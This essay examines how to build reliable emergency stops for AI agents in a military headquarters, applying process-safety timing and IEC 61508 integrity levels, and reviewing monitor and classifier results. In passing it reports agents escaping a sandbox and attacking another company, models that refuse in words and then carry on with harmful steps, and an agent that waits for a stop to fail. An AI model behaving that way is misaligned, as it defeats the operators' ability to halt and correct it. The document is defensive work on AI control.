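Sahoo's limit on an agent's hard-to-reverse actions bears directly on this problem, because it caps how much staff would have to repair after a stop. Looking something up in a database scores 0, and sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. If ι(*a*) is the score of action *a*, the total after *t* actions is

C(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*aₜ*)

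The agent must pause once C(*t*) ≥ B, where B is the commander's budget.

Suppose the headquarters agents share a budget of 1.0. They order the convoy to turn back (0.6), reserve the fuel (0.1), and then send the drone away from the bridge (0.3). These actions use up the budget, so the agents pause. The pause helps because they can't issue the two orders for 02:30 until the duty officer has reviewed the situation.

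But the formula counts an action only once the agent has taken it, so the drone has already left by the time the agents pause. An agent with a total of 0.9 could take an action that scores 1 before it had to pause. A stricter rule would add the next action's score beforehand and make the agent ask permission if the total reached the budget. In the example, the agents would have stopped at 0.7, with the drone still watching the bridge. Sahoo does require agents to show their planned actions and the projected total, so a commander who was paying attention could step in earlier.

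The budget is only a proposal, which Sahoo illustrates with an invented surveillance mission. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibrating against real agents, so a budget of 1.0 or 5 is a guess until then.

### Whether combat allows a safe state

A serious objection is that a command system in combat, unlike a factory, may have no safe idle state, because the enemy keeps attacking when the agents stop. If an agent is assigning interceptors to incoming missiles, halting it could kill people within seconds, but so could letting it continue if it has started to pick the wrong targets. An enemy might also try to cause the halt by feeding in false data so that the safeguards restrict agents that were working properly. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the safeguards' thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits, which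 would make the attack harder to aim but wouldn't prevent it.

No state will be harmless, as the objection says, but a safe state only has to do acceptably little harm, which in combat means less harm than the other options. A stop can also be partial. Sahoo proposes five levels of control, set by a score equal to the worst of six measurements, such as how well the agents respond to corrections. As the score falls, the agents move from normal operation to closer monitoring, then to reversible actions only, then to protecting themselves and asking permission for every action. At the lowest level, they carry out a safe behaviour chosen in advance. A governance system outside the agents enforces the restrictions by taking away tools. In Sahoo's scenario, the agents are limited to reversible actions for about five minutes and then recover without abandoning the mission.

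Sahoo's examples of the lowest level are returning to base, holding position and powering down, which suit a surveillance drone. For an air-defence battery, powering down is the harm the objection describes, so the battery would need a different lowest level. It could switch to an older automatic mode that follows fixed rules without an AI model, or the agent could still be allowed to engage incoming missiles while crews decide about every aircraft. Either option has to be ready beforehand, since nobody can restore an abandoned control mode or train a crew during an attack.

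These replies work for most of what agents now do in headquarters, such as moving supplies and summarising reports, because people can do that work more slowly and accept the delay. They are weaker for a defence that has to act faster than people can and has no simpler automatic mode. Stopping the agent in that case means accepting whatever attacks get through, and a commander should know that before assigning the defence to an agent.

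## What triggers a stop and how fast it must act

Every stop has a deadline, after which halting the agent no longer prevents the harm. The deadline may be seconds away for an air-defence battery under attack, or the next morning for a mistaken fuel reservation. Engineers at process plants work out this deadline first, then check that the whole stop function can meet it.

### Process safety time

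They call the deadline the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, describes it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function doesn't act. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require the response time to stay within it, according to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026). (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is an automatic shutdown.)

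The response time is a sum. For a plant, Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, adds up the times that the sensor, the logic and the final element need. Even this can be hard to pin down. A refinery example in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) estimates one shutdown at anywhere from 15 to 60 seconds. An agent needs two more terms, because a person may have to decide and because actions already begun carry on after the agent stops:

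detection + decision + transmission + enforcement + completion < process safety time

Stopping an agent has five stages. Detection lasts from the failure until a person or automated monitor identifies it, and decision lasts from then until the person or monitor orders a stop. Transmission is the time the command takes to reach the credential service. Enforcement is the time that service takes to start refusing the agent's requests, and completion is the time needed to cancel or recall whatever the agent has already started.

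A common rule of thumb is to keep the response time under half the safety time. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary, since the margin exists to absorb slowing as the equipment ages. A valve in dirty fluid begins to stick, while an electrical switch hardly changes. A stop that initially takes half the safety time can slow by about 7% a year for ten years and still act in time. Stops for agents can also slow down, for instance when the officer on watch gets more screens to check.

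### Timing the stop at headquarters

In the headquarters example, the false report of an armoured column arrives at 02:10. Suppose that 30 seconds later the agents order the convoy to turn back. At 02:11 they redirect the drone, and at 02:14 the trucks reach a place where they can turn. The convoy's safety time is then four minutes.

The table compares the duty officer's stop with an automatic one. The automatic stop enforces a limit in the services. Without a person's approval, the agents may redirect only one convoy or drone every five minutes. The drone request at 02:11 breaks this limit.

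| Part of the response | Duty officer | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 360 s, until the officer sees the camera image | 60 s, until the drone request |
| Decision | 60 s | 1 s |
| Transmission | 5 s | 1 s |
| Enforcement | 5 s | 1 s |
| Completion | 60 s to radio the convoy | 120 s to check the camera and radio the convoy |
| **Total** | **490 s** | **183 s** |

The officer's stop takes twice as long as the convoy allows. A faster credential service would save at most ten seconds, which would not be enough because detection alone takes longer than the safety time. The automatic stop meets the deadline with 57 seconds to spare, and the drone never leaves the bridge. But it breaks the half-time rule, and most of its response still depends on a person reaching the drivers by radio at night.

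For the two orders due at 02:30, the safety time is 20 minutes. The officer's stop at 02:17 leaves plenty of time for a clean-up program to withdraw them. A human trigger can therefore be fast enough for one of an agent's actions and too slow for another, so a headquarters needs a deadline for each kind of action.

When the clock starts also matters. Dearden starts it when the shutdown triggers, because engineers may not be able to tell when the original failure began. On that basis, the automatic stop uses 123 of the 180 seconds available, leaving the same 57 seconds. In the officer's case, though, this method would leave out the six minutes when nobody knew anything was wrong, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a ten-second stop that always comes too late.

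### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program kept trading while its staff tried to work out why. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order in the case, sets out the events. (Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Days earlier, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer checked whether an order had been filled. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it sent out millions more, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

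Knight had plenty of warning signs. From 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the disabled function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. They couldn't tell where the positions came from, so they looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault.

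So Knight spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis, which a stop doesn't require. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

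Knight could also have had an automatic stop. The account where the positions gathered had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about a second.

A rule requiring such controls already applied to Knight. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks on any order handled by electronic systems before it reaches the market. The checks block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, look like duplicates, or fall outside set prices and sizes. Only authorised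 people may use the connection, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of trades. The broker alone generally controls the financial checks, so a customer can't raise its own limit during the day. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Much of this would carry over to a command system. For example, the message system could reject duplicate orders and cap how many units the agents may redirect. But a headquarters has no single measure of the harm a wrong order might do, whereas a broker can count its exposure in dollars.

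### Choosing what to watch

Besides limits, a headquarters could use software that looks for unusual behaviour, a second AI model that judges each request, or a person to trigger a stop.

| Trigger | In the headquarters cell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on rate, spending or scope | Agents may redirect one convoy or drone every five minutes | Allows any harmful action under the limit, and blocks quick responses to real attacks |
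| Anomaly detector | Compares tonight's orders with those of past nights | Accepts harm that looks routine, and flags sound responses to new events |
| Model-based monitor | A second model reads each request and judges whether it is safe | May make the same mistake as the agent |
| Human judgement | The duty officer checks the camera | Slow, and attention fades |

Fixed limits are the fastest triggers and the easiest to test, but the limit in the headquarters trips because two things moved within a minute, and it would have tripped even if the column had been real.

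A model-based monitor can interpret more, but if it receives the same false sensor report, it will probably classify the orders as sensible. The duty officer does better because the camera provides a second source of information. A simple program that required the sensor and camera to agree before any convoy turned would work better than a very capable monitor that received only the sensor data. The rest of the stop function can't act on a problem that the trigger misses.

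### What people and monitors caught in 2026

The largest published comparison of human and automatic review comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They caught about one in seven of the dangerous commands, while a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, caught nearly nine in ten of them.

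People also got worse during a session, catching about one in six early on but only one in twenty after 50 or more requests. An officer approving 60 agent requests an hour would reach that point within the first hour. People caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

A trained officer would probably catch more than the result suggests, because the testers were working on a practice project with nothing at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

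The classifier did far worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 requests that left the scope or risk of a task unclear, such as cancelling a job without naming it precisely, and examined 253 resulting actions. The system missed about four in five of the dangerous ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. This was partly because some actions never went to the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened it, but military orders often leave details to the person carrying them out, so a headquarters should expect results closer to those of the independent test until it has run its own.

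Offline monitoring reviews activity afterwards, so it can't trigger an urgent stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports wider use of it across most of the company's internal work with agents. It could reveal a pattern over several weeks, but it would come too late to save a convoy with a four-minute deadline.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Lowering any detector's threshold for flagging actions can catch more dangerous ones, but it also stops more harmless work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates this tradeoff with a two-stage classifier. A fast filter with a low threshold checks each action, and a slower stage checks the flagged actions again.

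On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked about one harmless action in 12. Adding the second stage cut this to one in 250. But on a separate set of only 52 real cases, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from about one in 15 to one in six.

At 60 requests an hour, the headquarters agents make 1,440 a day. The filter alone would raise about 120 false alarms a day, and officers who get that many will soon stop taking them seriously. Both stages together would raise about six. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the two-stage system would catch about one real danger a day. Most of its alarms would still be false, even with a very low false-alarm rate, because dangerous requests are rare.

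One solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The stop mechanism can block only the request if it is suspicious, but revoke all 13 agents' credentials after a breach of a hard limit. Anthropic's system similarly refuses a flagged action and lets the agent look for a safer way, but stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. It then hands over to a person, or ends the program if nobody is there.

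This means a false alarm does little harm, but it also gives a persistent agent several attempts. If each dangerous request independently has a one-in-six chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 42%. For actions such as turning a convoy, a single refusal should probably be enough to stop the agent.

### Drift

Some harm builds up through steps that each look acceptable. An agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it outside the organisation. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) calls this "safety drift" and tries to predict it before the last step.

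They give an agent one of five risk levels, from "safe" through "mild", "elevated" and "critical" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be reversed. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated the chance of moving between levels at each step. No agent went straight from "safe" to "violated". But an agent at "safe" had a 32% chance of moving to "mild" and a 14% chance of moving to "elevated". The chance of a violation on the following step was 13% from "mild" and 7% from "elevated". The chance of a violation within two steps was therefore

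0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, although no first step was itself a violation. From "mild", the chance within five steps was 46%. The monitor intervenes when such a probability passes a set threshold.

In 72 further runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

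The type of task may explain most of the monitor's success, however. In the study's 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations and wrongly flagging 12% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori also acknowledge that their labels don't show whether an agent removed private details before sending an email, and that all the tasks were simulated. The result is a good argument for tracking what an agent has done so far, but weak evidence that this monitor would work in a headquarters.

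*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem. Several models refused a harmful request in words, then began carrying it out in later steps, often by inspecting files. The refusal was only text, and the surrounding program did not treat it as final. An orchestrator could partly fix this by treating a refusal as a trigger and removing the tools for that task.

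Drift can also continue across tasks. If agents increase a depot's fuel reserve by 2% a day, the reserve doubles in 35 days, but a detector that compares each day with the previous week would not flag the change. A limit measured from the last amount a person approved would catch the increase.

### Sahoo's Control Quality Score

The five levels of control that Sahoo proposes depend on a continuously updated Control Quality Score. It is the lowest of six measures, which each run from 0 to 1:

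CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

The table gives the values in Sahoo's invented mission with eight surveillance drones.

| Measure | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*₁: agents understand instructions as intended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| *n*₂: corrections change behaviour as much as intended | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| *n*₃: agents' beliefs match the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
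| *n*₄: share of the irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *n*₅: agents and operator have compared notes recently | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *n*₆: share of agents that respond and follow orders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

The agents work normally while the score is above 0.8, and drop one level each time it falls below 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Monitoring is closer between 0.6 and 0.8, and includes small test corrections that look like ordinary commands. The limit to reversible actions starts below 0.6.

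False sensor data lowers the score at minute 23, and at minute 28 one drone largely ignores a correction. The agents cannot take irreversible actions again until minute 33. At that point the commander resets the drone's disputed beliefs and has it rebuild them from verified sources. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

Taking the minimum prevents good results from hiding a bad one. At minute 28 the average of the six measures is 0.78, which would have restricted nothing. But the arithmetic has problems. The ignored correction scores 0.67, so on its own it would have led only to closer monitoring. Sahoo gets this figure by dividing the drone's actual compliance, 0.4, by a target of 0.6, although the other values in that row imply a target of 1. Using a target of 1 throughout would have made the overall score 0.40, on the border of the next level. The share of agents following orders also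 stays at 1.0 even though one of the eight is not following them.

Sahoo has not tested the score on real agents, and nobody has settled how to calculate the distance between what an officer meant and what an agent understood. Sahoo also leaves open whether a commander can keep up with the extra monitoring during a mission.

In the headquarters, the belief measure would miss the false column at first, because at 02:10 the duty officer has no reason to disagree with the agents. The irreversibility measure would react sooner. If the convoy order uses 0.6 of a budget of 1.0, the score falls to 0.4 and the agents can no longer send the drone away, whether or not the order was correct.

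## How reliable a stop must be and how that is shown

A stop designed to be fast enough can still fail when it is needed, for example because a relay has stuck or a server is down. Engineers in factories and process plants therefore set a limit on how often a stop may fail. Their field is called functional safety, and its basic standard, IEC 61508, covers protective functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment.

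### From tolerable risk to an integrity level

How reliable a stop must be depends on how often serious accidents would happen without it and how often the command will accept them. Suppose that without a stop the headquarters agents would cause a serious accident, such as sending a convoy into friendly artillery fire, about once a year, and that the command will accept one every 200 years. The stop must then cut the risk by a factor of 200. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed, can therefore be at most 1 in 200, or 0.005.

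IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop for engineers, gives each level's figures for stops that are rarely needed, and the instrument maker PR electronics gives them for stops in frequent use.

| Level | Rare demands: PFD | Risk reduction factor | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
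| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The headquarters stop falls under SIL 2. The level also settles how carefully its builders have to specify, program and check it.

Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker, draws the line between rare and frequent demands at one a year. When demands are rare, a broken stop causes harm only if an emergency occurs before the next test finds the fault. When demands are frequent, an emergency nearly always occurs before the next test, so the accident rate depends mainly on how often the stop breaks.

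The same equipment can face both kinds of demand. A duty officer might halt all 13 agents once a year. But if the agents together make 60 requests an hour and one in a thousand is dangerous, a check that refuses individual requests has to work more than 500 times a year.

Real machines reach these levels. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists the emergency stop on its robot arms at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 3. That is about one dangerous failure a year among 4,000 robots running continuously. Machine builders often use a different scale, the ISO 13849 performance levels a to e, and Doosan's emergency stop has the highest, level e.

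### One path, tested once a year

A stop that sits unused can break without anybody noticing. Suppose that a single path from the officer's button to the credential check develops hidden, dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and that staff test it every *T* hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test the path works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. It climbs in a straight line from zero to λ*T*, and then the next test brings it back to zero. An emergency may come at any point on the way up, so the PFD is the average:

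PFD ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

Take a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one hidden fault in 57 years, and a yearly test (8,760 hours). The PFD is then

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³

This is within SIL 2, which spans a factor of ten, but misses the command's own target of 0.005. Testing every six months would lower the PFD to 0.0044 and meet the target without new equipment. For frequent demands, the same path would only reach SIL 1 because its failure rate is above one per million hours.

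The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but real tests miss some. The 61508 Association gives the example of a shut-off valve in a plant. Staff close the valve, time how long it takes to close and inspect it, but they don't check whether it leaks once closed. Such leaks make up 15% of its failures, and a valve that leaked while closed contributed to the accident at the Torrance refinery. A fault that the test can't reveal remains until somebody replaces or overhauls the valve. When the calculation realistically allows for the faults that tests miss, the example's risk reduction falls from 717 to 295.

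In a full test at the headquarters, someone would press the real button to revoke a dummy agent's credential. The test would then send a harmless request with that credential to the message, supply and drone services to see whether each one refuses it. Revoking one idle agent wouldn't show that the services can drop 13 busy ones together. But software is easy to test often. A headquarters could run the dummy test every night, whereas a plant may have to halt production to close a valve.

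### A second path and what it shares with the first

Suppose the command adds a second way to halt the agents, a switch that cuts their network link, and either one is enough on its own. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed after *t* hours is (λ*t*)². Its average between tests is (λ*T*)²/3. With the same failure rate and a yearly test, that average is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, some 86 times lower than with one path.

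Few pairs of safeguards are that independent. One power cut may disable both, or one technician may wire both wrongly from the same drawing. At Knight Capital, one attempted repair gave seven healthy servers the fault of the eighth. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write β for the share of faults that hit both paths at once. Leaving out repair times, the formula that the 61508 Association takes from the standard becomes

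PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

The first term covers two separate faults that happen to overlap, and the second covers the shared ones. With β at 10%, the result is

0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁴

The second path makes the stop about nine times less likely to fail and moves it just inside SIL 3. Shared causes account for 91% of the remaining risk of failure. A third path with the same β would reduce that risk by less than a tenth, while lowering β to 5% would nearly halve it. After the second path, money is therefore better spent on keeping the paths independent than on adding more.

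Little can be concluded from a result so close to a boundary. The association's own pair of valves has a failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and with an allowance for repairs the result is 1.05 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. β is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests, and the association complains that engineers typically use a cautious figure without working it out for their own equipment.

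ISO 13849 uses a points list to score protection against failures with a shared cause. Wen and Tan gave 80 points to their prototype emergency stop for driverless vehicles, which runs on two different processors. The standard requires at least 65. They also estimated that the processors' self-checks detect 96% and 93% of dangerous faults, which was enough for performance level d. A similar review for the headquarters would check whether the button and the network switch depend on the same power supply, administrator account or software update.

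### The parts add up

Because every part of a stop has to work, the PFDs of the parts add up when they are small:

PFD of the stop ≈ trigger + decision + channel + final element

In the 61508 Association's plant, the sensors contribute 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the logic 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the valves 1.05 × 10⁻³. The valves account for four-fifths of the total, and improving the logic would barely reduce it.

For AI agents, the weak part is usually the detector. If a detector misses half of all hazards and the credential check behind it fails once in a thousand demands, the automatic stop fails on 50.05% of hazards. A perfect check would reduce that only to 50%, and both figures are far from SIL 1. A monitor that caught nine hazards in ten, roughly the best trial result for Anthropic's classifier, would only bring the stop to the edge of SIL 1.

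A supplier could still quote an excellent PFD for this detector, and the number might be correct. The λ*T*/2 calculation counts only breakdowns, and the detector is working as designed when it misses a hazard that its design can't recognise. Very reliable electronics can therefore give a detector an excellent PFD even if it is poor at recognising hazards.

The manual stop and the automatic stop therefore need separate claims. For the manual stop, the command might claim that all 13 credentials stop working within five seconds of the officer pressing the button, with a PFD below 10⁻³. That claim doesn't cover whether the officer will notice a problem in time. For the automatic stop, the command might claim that the services refuse a second redirection within five minutes, again with a stated PFD. A fixed limit can support a strong claim because a program can count redirections almost perfectly,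 but the claim doesn't cover harm done without exceeding the limit. A model-based monitor would have a measured detection rate but no SIL.

Doosan's robots already have this separation. Their protective stop, which a pressure mat or light curtain triggers when somebody comes too close, is rated at SIL 2 and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, about six times the rate for the emergency stop on the same arm.

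### Random and systematic failures

All of these formulas describe equipment that breaks at unpredictable moments. The software company itemis points out that IEC 61508's numbers apply to these random hardware failures, and that the standard treats systematic faults differently. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, software or procedures. It recurs whenever the same conditions occur, and only a change to the design or procedure removes it.

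For example, the message system fails to recheck credentials before it delivers a delayed order. It will pass every yearly test that uses only immediate orders. A duplicate server running the same program won't help, because it contains the same mistake.

IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specifying, writing and checking software, which get stricter as the level rises. As a result, the stop as a whole has a numerical target, but nobody has to show that its software meets its share of that target. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an apparent oddity and know of very few cases in which anybody has shown it.

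Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find it "astonishing" that users of the standard still can't agree on what following its methods for a given SIL proves about the finished system. They think the methods are a reasonable way to get good software, but complain that the industry has collected little evidence of how well they work. So when a supplier says its software is "SIL 3", it is usually describing how its programmers worked.

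### What failure-free tests can prove

The other way to judge software is to run it many times and count the failures. If each demand fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 99% confidence that *p* is below 0.001, the run has to be long enough that a worse system would get through it less than one time in a hundred:

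0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600

Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure, along with 46,000 demands for a PFD of 10⁻⁴. At 95% confidence, 3,000 demands are enough for a PFD of 10⁻³.

Waiting for 4,600 real emergencies is impractical at one a year. An automated test that revokes a dummy credential every minute would complete 4,600 trials in a little over three days, provided that nothing fails. Critical software can rarely be tested to its required reliability this quickly. It is possible here only because an emergency stop has a modest reliability target and a short task.

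In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the computer, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. But a system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing to show the same reliability. They warn that few systems can be tested that quickly. Revoking a credential comes close, though checking that three services have refused the agent takes longer than a tenth of a second.

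Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed the debugging of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Debugging first removes the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence that the changed code is reliable. If the credential check fails on the 4,000th test and a programmer fixes it, the safest course is to restart the count of successful tests from zero.

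They also give a rule of thumb: if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should put its chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing at 50:50. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a very simple design. Having two teams write separate versions helps less than one might hope, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

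In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that the best PFD anyone can prove for software depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for. They were rejecting many readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper, that nobody can prove a PFD better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any software. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts were now whether the test equipment was realistic and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure could be trusted.

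According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the count of 4,600 also depends on several conditions. The testers must notice every failure, and the software must start each demand in the same state, with nothing left over from the last one. The mix of inputs in the tests must be identical to the mix in real use, not just similar. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. Tests without that combination would not show how reliable the software is at a new site where the combination occasionally occurs.

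Their other example, which is closer to a battlefield, is a program whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working. A headquarters that tests its stop 4,600 times on an unjammed network has learned little about how the stop will behave under jamming.

### Whether a stop for agents can have a SIL

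The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to set out where AI fits into this scheme. Their 2024 technical report, TR 5469, grades AI both by how well engineers can check the technology and by how close it is to the safety function. The full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 offers no route to approval inside a safety function for technology that existing safety standards can't cover and that no other known method can show to be safe. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to need extra methods at best, and some probably have no known method. Large language models almost certainly belong to the group with no known method. But if the AI is outside the safety function and segregated well enough that it can't affect that function, TR 5469 lets engineers apply the existing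 standards as usual, whatever kind of AI it is.

This is the basis for claiming a SIL for the enforcement path only, from the officer's button to the check that refuses the agents' requests. The path needs no model and can be very small. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that a nuclear reactor's protection system could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. A headquarters may replace its agents' model several times a year, and each replacement makes the old detection rates doubtful. The evidence for the enforcement path still holds, because the check receives the same signal from the same button.

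An ordinary credential service, however, is large. It may handle logins for thousands of staff and rely on databases and network software. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that when the safety part of a program can't be separated from the rest, the rest has to meet the same SIL. The headquarters would do better to put a tiny extra check in front of each service. This would test only whether somebody has pressed stop, and refuse every agent request if so. Engineers could test both of its states thoroughly and leave the large login system out of the claim.

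The main objection to multiplying the accident rate by the PFD is that this assumes emergencies occur independently of whether the stop is working. That is reasonable for an overheating tank, but an agent that plans might wait for the stop to fail before taking a dangerous action. Suppose the enforcement path is out of service for 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year. If dangerous actions come at random, one in a thousand will fall within those hours, but if a tenth of them coincide with the outages, the effective PFD is 0.1, a hundred times worse than the calculated one.

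This doesn't require a hostile agent. One that floods the network with requests gives the officer a reason to stop it and may also slow down the stop command, so a single cause produces the emergency and the failure. A deliberate adversary is worse, because it can look for the one input that nobody tested. Ladkin and Littlewood mention in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew how to switch on a maintenance mode could keep a safety function out of action almost continually. They leave that problem to security specialists. (Attackers have in fact gone after industrial safety controllers.)

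TR 5469 has a category for AI that is outside the safety function but still affects it indirectly, and one of its examples is a technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. The headquarters agents have this effect each time they make a mistake. If an assessor put them in this category and found no accepted method for checking their model, there would be no route to approval. An assessor who accepted that the agents were fully segregated could proceed under the existing standards. TR 5469 gives a sandbox as an example of segregation, which looks less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026.

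The objection rules out a single SIL for the whole stop, including detection, but it is much weaker against a claim for the enforcement path alone. An agent can exploit odd inputs only if it can send them, and it can send very little to a check that reads only the state of a button. Timing is harder to deal with, but if the services refuse agent requests whenever the check is down, an outage stops the agents. The claim still assumes that the agents can't reach the path or degrade it. That assumption needs a security argument, which no formula can convert into a failure rate.

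So a careful command could claim SIL 2 for the path from the button to the refusal, on the stated condition that the agents can't influence that path. SIL 3 would need good evidence that the two paths share few causes of failure, which is hard to get when both run on the same network.

The target is also uncertain, because it rests on a guess that the agents would cause one serious accident a year without a stop. A plant can base such an estimate on decades of records, but a headquarters has almost none. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65*, gives several reasons why the guess won't soon improve: agents can change roles, incidents may not be reproducible, and output that varies for the same input makes risk hard to quantify. Belliardi is the secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation but was giving personal views. If the true rate were one accident a month, a stop that just met the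 target based on one a year would not be reliable enough.

### Standards still in draft

TR 5469 surveys methods and contains no binding requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements will cover AI inside a safety function. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, they will also cover safety functions without AI that keep an AI system safe, which is the case that matters for stopping agents. The British standards body BSI says the text will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

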